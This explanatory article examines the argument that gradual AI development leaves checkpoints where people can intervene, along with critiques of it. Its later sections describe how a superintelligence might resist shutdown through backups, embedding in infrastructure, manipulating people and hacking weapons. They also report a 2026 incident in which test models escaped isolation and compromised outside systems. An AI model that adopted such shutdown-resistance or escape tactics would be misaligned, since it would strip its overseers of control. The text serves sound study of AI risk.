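# Swoboda et al. on the argument that gradual AI development leaves checkpoints for intervention

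## What is the checkpoints argument, and where does it come from?

The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, or Checkpoints argument, is a sceptical reply to the claim that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction. The sceptics hold that a dangerous superintelligence could arise only after several steps, and that people could notice the danger and change course at each one. The name comes from *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025). Six of the seven researchers work in philosophy departments or institutes in Belgium, Poland and the Netherlands. The seventh, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in AI development. His employer has therefore taken a public position in the dispute, though this doesn't show whether the paper's reasoning is sound.

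The preprint dates from January 2025. A peer-reviewed version by Swoboda and colleagues appeared online in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* on 25 November 2025 and is in the March 2026 issue. Both versions have the same abstract. The premises and quotations below come from the preprint.

Academics such as Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark have written at length about the dangers of superintelligent AI, while doubters have mostly made their case in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts. Swoboda and colleagues found hardly any scholarly work that developed these doubts systematically, naming a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon as the exception. To correct this imbalance, they wrote out three of the doubters' popular arguments, each as premises and a conclusion, and examined whether the premises are true and the conclusion follows. Besides the Checkpoints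 argument, they cover the Distraction Argument, that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does today, and the Argument from Human Frailty, that curbing human carelessness and malice would deal with the danger without special work on superintelligence.

Swoboda et al. use "existential risk" to mean mainly the risk of human extinction. The Checkpoints argument responds to a scenario that begins with the difficulty of specifying what people want a machine to do. King Midas, for example, got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then could not eat. Instrumental goals such as staying in operation and acquiring resources will help an AI system achieve whatever final goal it has, so it has a reason to resist correction or shutdown. If it can also improve its own intelligence, each improvement may make the next one easier, until it becomes a superintelligence,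 Bostrom's term for an intellect far beyond human performance in virtually every domain of interest. On this account, people could no longer regain control by then.

### Pinker, Richards and colleagues, and Schmidt

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker gives the shortest version of the argument. In his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he imagined a "Doomsday Computer" that is malevolent, all-powerful, always running and tamperproof, and his remedy was "Don't build one." In the extract that appeared as Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, the remark follows a longer case against the scenario. Pinker mainly argues that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that it does not confer unlimited power either, because a thinker has to learn about the world by testing explanations against it, one domain at a time. He adds that without human cooperation a power-hungry AI would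 remain "an impotent brain in a vat". He uses an example from the computer scientist Ramez Naam, in which a superintelligent AI might design a faster microprocessor in an instant, but somebody would still have to manufacture it in a plant that needs vast amounts of energy and materials from all over the world.

Pinker repeated the advice in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He explained that a machine could get its processors, infrastructure and robots only if its victims worked to give it control of "vast portions of the engineered world".

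Pinker also described AI as a technology like any other, "developed incrementally" and tested before use. He thought the concept of artificial general intelligence was barely coherent, and in 2018 he knew of no project to build it. On that view, nobody had to give anything up to follow the advice "don't build one", but following it would require much more now that companies such as OpenAI openly pursue general intelligence.

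*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a July 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema*, is the source of the word "checkpoint" and most of the argument's detail. Blake Richards, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar, who are academics in Montreal, wrote it with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. They were answering a May 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, which had called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

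Richards and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible, and ask what would have to happen before it could wipe people out. They write that one species causes another's extinction by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consumption, or by altering the other's climate or niche, and they find a checkpoint on each of these paths.

AI does not yet compete with people for resources, because people supply its energy, raw materials, chips and networks. A superintelligent AI might decide that humans were superfluous if mining, shipping, power generation, chip manufacturing, data-centre construction, cable-laying and the logistics connecting them all ran without people. Until then it would have reason to preserve humanity, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen. The path to a fully automated economy would be long, and each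 major step would be "a natural checkpoint for human intervention". Richards and colleagues expected robotics to keep lagging behind AI because physical machines cannot be copied almost instantly, as software can.

They consider weapons in place of hunting. An AI with autonomous control over weapons of mass destruction could kill large numbers of people, but governments would first have to build such systems, and people should then do everything they can to stop them. On the environmental path, the checkpoint is the growth of AI's own infrastructure and energy use, since "data centers do not build themselves."

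Swoboda et al. also raise the objection that a superintelligence might manipulate people into building the power plants or deploying the weapons for it. They propose working on the manipulation that already exists, through AI literacy and software similar to anti-phishing tools, because they argue that speculating about a superintelligence's tactics yields no concrete measures. Their argument depends heavily on this answer, since each checkpoint is a safeguard only while people remain able to refuse.

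At the Brilliant Minds conference in Stockholm in 2016, Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, spoke about the last resort of switching the machines off. Responding to warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, he asked whether humans would not notice that computers had begun trying to destroy them, "and start turning off the computers". Swoboda and colleagues quote only this question, in a slightly different wording that Scientific American also printed. Business Insider's *Eric Schmidt dismissed the AI fears* and Gizmodo's *This is What Eric Schmidt Thinks About AI Fears* give a longer version, in which Schmidt himself raises the obvious objection that people would race to switch machines off while the AI moved from one computer to another, until it reached the last one and nobody could stop it. "It's a movie," he said, and the world as it stood supported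 no such scenario. He did think that keeping AI systems interruptible required work, however. An op-ed he wrote with Sebastian Thrun, the subject of Business Insider's *Eric Schmidt says AI doomsday scenarios 'worth thoughtful consideration'*, mentions Google's research on making sure that people can interrupt an AI system whenever they need to.

In a footnote, Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that Schmidt seems to have changed his view by 2023. That May, he told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that his concern about AI was "actually existential", according to Business Insider's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt says AI poses an 'existential risk'* (2023). The change is smaller than it sounds, because Schmidt defined existential risk as very many people harmed or killed, which falls short of extinction. He was thinking of AI that finds unknown software flaws or new kinds of biology, and of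 misuse by "evil people". Swoboda and colleagues observe that this worry concerns malicious use more than superintelligence, and a person could hold it and still expect humanity to switch off a rogue machine.

Schmidt's remarks in December 2024 bear more directly on what he had said in Stockholm. Confino (2024), in *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*, reported an interview in which Schmidt said that once a system can improve itself, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it". He added that somebody should be ready to unplug it and that people need to ensure the AI cannot counteract the attempt. In 2016 he had assumed that people would notice and act, but eight years later he was urging them to prepare.

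### The reconstruction

Swoboda and colleagues turn this material into three premises and a conclusion. In slightly plainer words than theirs:

1. A superintelligent AI that threatens humanity can come about only by way of several distinct checkpoints.
2. These checkpoints include, and there may be others:
   - a. building a superintelligent AI, or not building it;
   - b. giving up control over the resources that it needs to exist and function;
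   - c. developing a fully automated economy;
   - d. granting it access to weapons of mass destruction or the means of biological warfare;
   - e. being able to shut it down if it begins to pose a threat.
3. Whenever people encounter a checkpoint, they have an opportunity to intervene and to prevent or reduce the existential risk.

Conclusion: people are therefore able, by deciding appropriately at these opportunities, to keep existential threats from superintelligent AI from becoming real.

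Swoboda et al. do not attribute the argument to any individual. They call their versions "a plausible reconstruction of a line of thought" and care more about stating it clearly enough for others to examine than about interpreting particular texts. They use Pinker, Richards and colleagues, and Schmidt as illustrations. A flawed premise in the reconstruction is therefore not necessarily a flaw in what any of these writers said, and each had reasons for doubt that the reconstruction leaves out. Pinker, for example, did not believe in the Doomsday Computer in the first place.

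According to Premise 1, AI development cannot go from today's systems to catastrophe in a single leap and has to pass through the checkpoints. If an AI could reach the same position by another route, the checkpoints would not protect anyone.

The list in premise 2 draws on all the sources. The choice whether to build comes from Pinker's advice. Control over resources, the automated economy and the weapons come from the *Noema* essay, and the shutdown comes from Schmidt. Richards and colleagues' remark about data centres has no separate entry, though control over resources partly covers it.

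The five checkpoints differ in kind. Identifiable people would decide whether to build a superintelligence and whether to give it weapons. A fully automated economy could come about without anyone deciding on it, through many separate purchases by firms that each have their own reason to replace workers, so there might be no clear point at which to intervene and nobody in a position to do it. Shutdown is a capacity that people may keep or lose. Swoboda and colleagues instead sort the checkpoints by time, and place only the choice whether to build before a superintelligence arrives. They find that checkpoint doubtful, but more promising than the four later ones, which they find unconvincing.

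Premise 3 is that every checkpoint gives people an opportunity to act. Someone can accept this without assuming that people will recognise a checkpoint when they reach it or agree on what to do there. The conclusion is similarly modest, since it concerns what people can do and is not a prediction of what they will do. Whether it follows from the premises is a separate question.

None of the premises is about speed. But Pinker explained that people would have time to respond because AI develops incrementally, and Richards and colleagues explained that they would because automation would take a long time.

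### Checkpoints as warnings and as chances to act

In the *Noema* essay, checkpoints also serve as warnings, a function the reconstruction omits. Richards and colleagues call them "red flags" that would help people identify when a hypothetical risk becomes more pressing and may need priority. Such a warning differs from an opportunity to intervene, even when one event provides both.

Suppose a company opens the first chip factory that runs without workers. The opening is evidence that AI depends on people less than before, and this evidence is useful even to people who have no say over the factory. But the opening is an opportunity to intervene only for someone who can close the factory or prevent the next one. Conversely, engineers may be able to switch off a dangerous system but wrongly believe that it is safe.

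Richards and colleagues need the warnings to support a conclusion about priorities. They argue that governments pass a limited number of laws and researchers can consider only so many risks at once. Societies already give some known existential risks low priority. For example, they spend relatively little on preventing asteroid strikes, though asteroids have hit the Earth before. With AI, they write, "we will know in advance" when extinction is becoming a more credible concern. They conclude that extinction risk from AI should not be a global priority now, ahead of present harms such as surveillance, disinformation and the effects of AI on workers. They do not want research on existential risk to stop, and they expect some of it, such as work on detecting manipulative behaviour in AI systems, to bring benefits soon.

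The reconstructed argument concludes that people are able to prevent catastrophe, which is something a person can accept while still wanting the risk of extinction from AI to top the political agenda. Swoboda and colleagues themselves suggest reading the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause as a practical application of the checkpoint principle. To conclude that preventing catastrophe should not be a priority yet, a sceptic also has to claim that the warnings will come early enough and that the postponed work can still be done in the time remaining. Richards and colleagues assert the first claim. They support the second mainly by saying that automating the economy will take a long time, since their argument about limited attention concerns the drawbacks of acting early rather than those of acting late.

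## Does the conclusion follow, and does gradual progress help?

Swoboda and colleagues word the conclusion more strongly than the premises allow. Premise 3 is that people have an opportunity at each checkpoint "to prevent or mitigate" the risk, but the conclusion is that they have "the ability to prevent" it. Suppose people could cut the remaining risk of extinction by only a tenth at each of five checkpoints. All three premises would be true, because a cut of a tenth is mitigation, but about 59% of the original risk would remain after the fifth cut, and people would never have been able to prevent it.

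Dropping "or mitigate" from Premise 3 closes this gap. A single checkpoint would then be enough for the conclusion, because a superintelligence that is never built can't threaten anyone. The other four would matter only as back-ups, and their value would depend on how likely each is to work.

The word "ability" is also ambiguous. A person at a locked safe can make the movements that would open it, but without the combination they can't open it in any useful sense. Likewise, some series of human decisions would prevent catastrophe, but to make them, people have to know which system is dangerous and when they have reached a checkpoint. They also have to act together, because a company can halt its own project but not its rivals'. Even people who know what to do and are able to do it often don't, as when drivers ignore speed limits.

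A sceptic who wants to conclude that the risk is low therefore also needs the premise that, at one or more checkpoints, people will probably notice the danger, agree on a response and carry it out while it still works. The reconstruction omits this premise, but much of the criticism by Swoboda and colleagues concerns it. They call recognition and cooperation "implicit assumptions" behind the choice of whether to build, and they doubt both.

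### Checkpoints that fail together

How much safer five checkpoints are than one depends on whether they would fail for the same reason. As an invented example, suppose each checkpoint has a 50% chance of stopping disaster. If the five are independent, like coin tosses, disaster requires five failures in a row, which has a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If instead the last four are certain to fail once people have passed the first checkpoint and built a superintelligence, only the first can prevent disaster, and the risk is 50%.

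Someone unsure whether the checkpoints would fail together or independently can average the two risks, weighted by credence. With 80% credence in joint failure and 20% in independence, the risk is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 3.1%, or about 41%. Joint failure accounts for 40 of those percentage points, so going from five checkpoints to ten would hardly change the result.

In this example, each failure also lowers the chance that the remaining checkpoints will work. After the first failure, the second checkpoint has only a 10% chance of working. If it fails too, joint failure looks more likely, and the third checkpoint's chance drops to about 6%. The four later checkpoints do have a plausible common cause of failure, since Swoboda and colleagues expect a superintelligence to be clever enough to get round all of them.

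Dependence can also lower the risk. If every failure short of catastrophe frightened people into doing better, so that the chance of success rose from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and then 90%, the risk would be about 0.1%, far below the figure for independent tosses.

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne handle dependence between four layers of safety by asking how likely each is to work if the earlier ones have failed. Scientific barriers may keep AI from becoming extremely powerful (a technical plateau), or humanity may ban the research (a cultural plateau). If powerful systems do arrive, their goals may give them no reason to destroy humanity (alignment), or people may detect and disable any that would (oversight). AI destroys humanity only if all four layers fail, so multiplying their chances of failure gives the risk. Cappelen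 et al. define destruction more broadly than Swoboda et al., counting near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as well as extinction, over a few thousand years.

| Estimate | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Risk of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | about 22% |
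| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | about 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | about 66% |

The strong optimist is nine times as confident as the pessimist in each layer, and ends up with a risk 6,561 times lower. (Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly give this as the ratio between the chances of survival, which differ by a factor of about three.) Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist's figures unreasonable and an estimate of at least 5% hard to avoid. Even someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving humanity must be 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work to keep the risk to 5%. The inputs are judgements, so the calculation cannot show that the risk is high, but it does show how much confidence a low estimate requires.

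The Checkpoints argument offers less reassurance than the table suggests. It assumes, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence might emerge with goals that conflict with human values, so it cannot rely on a technical plateau or alignment. The two remaining layers are a ban, which resembles the first checkpoint, and oversight, which roughly covers the other four. Success rates of 90%, 50% and 10% for each layer give risks of 1%, 25% and 81%. A sceptic such as Pinker, who doubts that superintelligence makes sense at all, can add the missing layers back, but most of the reassurance then comes from those doubts rather than from the checkpoints.

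### What slow diffusion would add

None of the premises is about speed, so people could pass all five checkpoints over forty years or in one weekend. Gradual development would support the missing premise by giving people time to notice a danger and agree on a response, and by letting them make their early mistakes with systems too weak to kill everyone.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) give a detailed reason to expect enough time to intervene. They separate the invention of AI methods from the making of products, the adoption of those products, and the slower changes in organisations and laws that follow. Each stage has its own speed limits, so they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives the examples of self-driving cars, which took decades because the technology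 had to learn by doing, and electricity, which required factories to reorganise.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor draw a conclusion close to the sceptics'. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and that the long causal chain between a new capability and its effects on society gives people "many points of leverage". They therefore worry less about how fast capabilities improve. Rapid progress in the laboratory would not refute their forecast of slow effects, because that forecast does not assume that capabilities will stop improving.

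This fits the checkpoint of a fully automated economy well. Firms have to buy the machines, retrain or dismiss their staff and satisfy regulators, which takes time and happens in public.

But the Checkpoints argument can use only part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. They consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent. They describe a future with AI far more advanced than that of 2025 but no superintelligence, and they write "We do not know" about what comes after it. An argument that grants superintelligence therefore cannot simply adopt their speed limits. They also acknowledge in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems come to improve themselves recursively, though they expect external bottlenecks to keep even that from producing superintelligence.

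Critics also question whether slowness makes a technology normal. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, argues that a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones, in which case experience with electricity would be a poor guide. Nor does time help unless someone uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor want societies to invest in resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb and adapt to harm, but governments have so far been reluctant to do so, a problem discussed in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

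### One shot or several?

A dispute in September 2025 over the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was about the other benefit, the chance to learn from mistakes. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. One of their reasons is that "humanity only gets one shot at the real test", so engineers cannot learn from failure as they do elsewhere.

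Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that this depends on a sudden leap from today's AI to superintelligence, which the book hardly defends. If progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, she wrote, "it follows that we'll have more than one shot at the goal." As evidence, she pointed out that AI had improved along fairly predictable trends. Yudkowsky had once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it spent years there. Collier still counts herself among those seriously worried about superintelligent AI. Most researchers she describes as relative optimists think the work is worth doing because they can learn something about later systems from today's.

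Max Harms, in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, agreed that slow progress helps and that researchers should study the systems they have, but denied that slow progress provides a second chance. He argued that the test that matters is the first misaligned system capable of taking over the world, and that experience with weaker systems consists of failures on "related goals that are likely easier". He compared this to deflecting an asteroid spotted late. Engineers have learned a great deal from earlier space missions, but they get only one attempt because missing would be lethal and irreversible.

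Harms also gave a reason why the lessons might not carry over. A system clearly too weak to take over has nothing to gain from scheming to do so, so the first system to scheme seriously might be the first one able to succeed. He called this uncertain and did not rest his case on it. He also pointed out that continuous progress need not be slow. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Collier had cited for its many chances to catch AI systems misbehaving, extrapolates existing trends and arrives at an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

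In a comment under Harms's post, Collier clarified that she saw a strong argument that "we might be fine because AI progress will be gradual", not that humanity would definitely be fine. She would have agreed with a book arguing that superintelligence carried an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone. She rejected the claim that it was certain to do so, and a reply to her conceded that the actual book does not establish that certainty.

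She also questioned whether every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world. Engineering a virus, for instance, may require many rounds of slow laboratory experiments however intelligent the designer is. This resembles Pinker's point that knowledge comes from testing ideas against the world. She expected a wide range of systems that exceed human experts but could not defeat humanity alone, and thought much would depend on how people responded while AI was in that range. This part of her case helps the Checkpoints argument most, because humanity could survive the failures of such systems.

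Much of the disagreement comes from treating two claims as one. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. Gradual progress bears on the second claim. It improves the odds that the critical try succeeds, but that try still can't be repeated.

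Some participants doubt that a critical try will ever come. One commenter expected successive waves of AI to take over more of the world's work and power, with developers correcting each wave's faults in the next and no single system on which everything depends. Another replied that this rejects the one-shot argument's premise that a critical try will come. To reject that premise, one has to believe that people, or the institutions and other AI systems around them, can contain a failure at every level of capability, including the highest. The later checkpoints would then have to work even against superintelligence, and gradual progress alone does not guarantee that they will.

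In the book's takeover story, a fictional company called Galvanic sets an AI named Sable to work on problems overnight. Sable starts planning its escape there, before customers have adopted it, so the slow diffusion of AI to hospitals or factories would offer little protection at that stage. Collier thought the story depended on a sudden jump in ability, but other commenters replied that each technical advance in it was comparable to those between recent generations of models.

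### Steady progress and sudden thresholds

A smooth rise in general ability can still rapidly change what a system can do. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues this using coding assistants, which went from somewhat useful in February 2025 to transforming software development by that November through ordinary improvements from one model to the next. It also borrows an example from chess, where computer engines gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale of playing strength. A grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90% ten years later.

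The chess figures are not quite consistent. On the standard Elo formula, an expected score of 90% corresponds to a lead of about 380 points, so reversing it takes a swing of about 760 points. That would take about 15 years at 50 points a year, which is not sudden, and about a year and a half at 500 points a year. The length of the changeover thus depends on the speed of the underlying progress. This matters for the Checkpoints argument because during the changeover an AI system sometimes outwits people and sometimes fails, so people would have evidence of the danger and a fair chance of surviving it.

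According to the post, dangerous abilities such as persuasion, virus design and AI research may arrive at different times, so researchers could study each one separately. But it also says that when the last ability arrives, the others will have had longer to develop. It predicts that automated AI research would speed up all the others, leaving less time for the transition when people needed it most.

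### Slow change without a clear moment to stop

If progress is slow enough, there may be no point at which stopping seems justified. Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts the usual "decisive" scenario, an abrupt catastrophe caused by something like a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative scenario, many smaller disruptions weaken economies, political institutions and public trust over years, and each makes the next harder to absorb. Eventually a modest shock that a healthier society would have survived sets off an irreversible collapse. She compares this to a boiling frog, and to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

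Her example is set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these events alone would have looked like the moment to halt AI development, and many of them result from separate choices by people who never meet.

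The accumulative scenario does not refute Premise 1, which concerns only superintelligent AI. Swoboda et al. are mainly concerned with extinction, while Kasirzadeh also counts an unrecoverable decline of civilisation as an existential catastrophe, and such a decline might not end in extinction. But her work shows that disaster could still come by another route even if every checkpoint on Swoboda et al.'s list were passed safely.

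A sceptic can fairly reply that slow change offers more occasions to act, as every year offers another chance to cut emissions. But acting may become harder. Cappelen and colleagues expect people to resist further AI development less and less as they build AI into their private lives, culture and economies. A commenter in the debate over Collier's review argued that in a gradual transition "there's no fire alarm", and gave the example of the stock market, where little of the value had depended on AI investment five years earlier. Another participant put the share by 2025 at more than 10% of the S&P 500, the index of large American companies, and expected a ban on further development to cause a large crash.

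People could respond by setting a threshold in advance and agreeing to stop when they reach it. Kasirzadeh suggests that choosing a threshold would require risk assessment, evidence from past trends, a range of expert opinion and regular updating. She leaves it to other work to determine where the threshold should be.

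## Could people still step in once a superintelligence exists?

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could still step in. They argue that sceptics who point to the four later checkpoints (resources, automation, weapons and shutdown) underestimate what a superintelligence could do.

### Resources and the automated economy

Because AI relies on people for its chips and electricity, Richards and colleagues think mutual dependence is more likely than competition. They also deny that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause a mass extinction, and many of the species that died out were likely more intelligent than plants. The example shows that a species can help cause extinctions without being intelligent, but it provides little evidence about how much intelligence would help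 an AI system that planned to cause one.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence would probably find ways to get resources without human help. It could earn money through high-speed trading, sway public opinion with persuasive posts, and impersonate people with better deepfakes. But it would still need human labour, since money buys electricity only if somebody runs the power station. The examples instead suggest that people may do this work without knowing they are helping a superintelligence. A contractor who receives an ordinary order and a prompt payment has no reason to refuse.

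A superintelligence's physical dependence on people would therefore protect them from extinction for a while, but it might not leave them in control. Richards and colleagues compare this dependence to people's need for oxygen-producing plants, yet people still clear forests. A superintelligence might need power-station engineers and chip makers but have no use for most other people.

A fully automated economy would end even this limited protection. The sceptics' case is strong here, because if any step between the mine and the data centre couldn't run without people, chips would eventually wear out and couldn't be replaced. Swoboda and colleagues don't address this checkpoint separately. They write that a superintelligence could manipulate existing economic systems, but this doesn't explain where the missing robots and factories would come from.

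A better reply is that companies would build robots anyway to save on wages, and that a superintelligence could help by designing better ones. Richards and colleagues expected robotics to lag behind AI, but they were extrapolating from a world where people do the engineering. Building and testing factories would still take time, even if a superintelligence designed them.

Academics writing about AI risk have paid little attention to these physical limits. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers and found that almost none discussed background conditions such as chips, server farms and investment. One exception was a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that improvements in AI will run into resource constraints and the difficulty of making ever smaller transistors. Bareis and colleagues are critical of the field, and their sample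 excludes the books and blogs where much of the debate takes place. Their finding also doesn't show that the physical limits would hold.

### Persuading people to help

Richards and colleagues propose AI literacy and defensive software to protect people against manipulation. Both are worth having against today's scams and against AI systems that persuade about as well as a good fraudster, but they are unlikely to be enough against a superintelligence, which would need only a few people to give in. Suppose 500 employees could each give an AI system access to the internet, and training makes each of them 99% likely to refuse. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all 500 refuse is less than 1%.

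Rules about who can authorise what may achieve more than training. If the same 500 employees work in 250 pairs, and the system gets access only when both members of a pair agree, the chance that no pair grants access rises to about 97.5%. The real figure would be lower, because an argument that persuades one colleague may well persuade the other. Still, a two-person rule doesn't require anyone to predict a superintelligence's tactics. However, it wouldn't stop a contractor who fills an ordinary order in good faith.

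### Weapons of mass destruction

The sceptics argue that an AI system can use weapons of mass destruction only if governments first give it control of them. Swoboda and colleagues reply that it could take control by hacking, using software flaws that the defenders don't know about.

A test of a current AI system already makes part of this answer hard to deny, namely that a superintelligence could get into many ordinary networks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network without human help in all 12 attempts in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. However, the model's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start.

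Weapons are a harder target. A government can keep launch controls off outside networks and require several people to act together, so an intruder would also have to deceive them. Biological weapons require laboratory work, so an AI system without robots would need people to do it. A sceptic can fairly say that hacking alone does not get an AI system past this checkpoint. But this assumes that governments keep these barriers, and they might remove some to react faster than a rival.

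### Switching it off

Swoboda and colleagues think Eric Schmidt badly underestimates the problem when he suggests turning off the computers. They describe several ways a superintelligence could prevent a shutdown. It could become so deeply embedded in power grids, banking and communications that switching it off would disrupt society. It could store backups across many networks and locations. It could also set up harmful procedures that a shutdown attempt would trigger, or merely convince people that it had.

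Hardware limits the second of these tactics. A stored copy does nothing until it runs, and a very large model needs many specialised chips, which draw a lot of power and sit in a limited number of buildings, so people would only have to search data centres. But they would need every owner in every country to cooperate, including those who didn't believe in the danger or were making money from the system. The disruption from a shutdown depends partly on earlier decisions, such as whether to keep hospitals and banks able to work without AI.

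OpenAI has since built something like the switch Schmidt had in mind. In November 2026 it announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A developer can evidently build a fast off switch for models on its own machines, but someone has to see a reason to use it, and it would not stop a copy running elsewhere.

The announcement followed an incident in July, when OpenAI was internally testing its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. The models got round the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they also compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had instructed them to target it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026)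 reported that the incident showed isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

A model can break into another company's computers while still running on its developer's chips. In that case it stops when the developer shuts those chips down, however many outside systems it has entered. To survive a shutdown, it would have to copy its files, find other suitable chips and keep using them unnoticed. The July incident is therefore good evidence that isolation can fail, but weaker evidence that a shutdown would fail.

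### How much does the definition settle?

Swoboda and colleagues base all these objections on Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as a system far beyond humans in virtually every domain, which they take to include planning, persuasion and manipulation. This is fair because the sceptics granted for the sake of argument that such a system might exist, so they can't then treat it as an ordinary computer.

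But being better than people at a task doesn't guarantee success at it. A chess program that no human can beat on equal terms will still lose if it starts with only a king against a full set of pieces. The definition compares abilities and leaves out the starting position, which here includes who controls the chips, how much time there is and whether anyone is already suspicious. Swoboda and colleagues write that a superintelligence "would anticipate human attempts to shut it down", which does follow from its intelligence. They add that it would put countermeasures in place beforehand, but here they partly assume the success they need to show, because whether the countermeasures worked would depend on access and hardware as well as intelligence.

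Human precedents are firmer evidence. Criminals break into bank networks, fraudsters impersonate company directors, and a few political leaders have taken over whole states. A superintelligence would by definition be better at the thinking involved in each. But those leaders relied on soldiers, officials and workers who obeyed them. These cases therefore make it plausible that an AI system could gain power through people, but give much less support to the idea that it could do without them.

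How much Swoboda and colleagues have to prove also depends on the claim they dispute, which is the Checkpoints argument's conclusion that people are able to prevent catastrophe. Several plausible ways around each checkpoint are enough to cast doubt on that conclusion. They aren't enough to show that catastrophe is likely, and Swoboda and colleagues don't say they are. They conclude that effective intervention after a superintelligence arrives "does not seem convincing".

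### Which checkpoints come first?

Several of the supposedly late checkpoints could arrive early. Companies can automate mines and chip factories with robots that are far from superintelligent, and they are building data centres now. Governments can make weapons autonomous with AI much less capable than a person. Richards and colleagues think such weapons are more likely to cause a disaster if the AI is flawed and not very intelligent. They point out that the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove* followed a simple program stored on tape.

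Only two of the four, granting a superintelligence access to weapons and switching it off, require one to exist, and people can prepare for both beforehand. The way Swoboda and colleagues sort the four therefore makes their objection that a superintelligence would outwit people look broader than it is. The objection does not apply to a board deciding whether to remove the last workers from a chip factory before any superintelligence exists. The board might still miss the danger, and its competitors might not show the same restraint.

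The earlier dates also create a problem for the sceptics, because checkpoints that people pass before a superintelligence arrives can't serve as safeguards afterwards. A superintelligence would depend on people for years if they still ran the mines, ports and power stations when it appeared, but not if robots had already taken over that work. Gradual development helps the sceptics' case in other ways, but it could make this problem worse by giving companies more time to automate first.

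AI may also be dangerous without superintelligence. Cappelen and colleagues describe a future in which millions of AI systems, each about as capable as a human, control large parts of the economy and weapons systems, and strategic competition with humans ends in humanity's destruction. This scenario falls outside the Checkpoints argument, but it would make automation and weapons the decisive checkpoints. A ban on superintelligence would not be enough to prevent it.

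### Keeping control for thousands of years

Even if people contained the first superintelligence, they would also have to contain its successors. Oversight is the last of Cappelen and colleagues' four layers of safety, and they see three main difficulties in making it work for a few thousand years. All three could arise even if no AI system outwits everyone at the first attempt.

Safety measures depend on bottlenecks that can fail. Suppose an AI system runs a power grid and a human operator has to approve every major change. An operator who is tired or doesn't understand a change may approve a disastrous one. A shutdown switch can also fail.

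Oversight would also have to be almost perfectly reliable, because small risks add up. An independent 0.1% chance of disaster each year adds up to about 3% over 30 years but 95% over 3,000. Keeping the total to 5% over 3,000 years would require an annual risk of about one in 58,000. Developers cannot yet demonstrate safety to a comparable standard. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI said it was still working towards safety cases, which are structured arguments about risk backed by evidence. It said that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be challenging, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

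An optimist can reply that AI will help make AI safer, so the annual risk will fall. This would greatly reduce the total risk over time. If the annual risk started at 0.1% and shrank by a hundredth of its value every year, the total would never exceed about 10%, however long humanity lasted.

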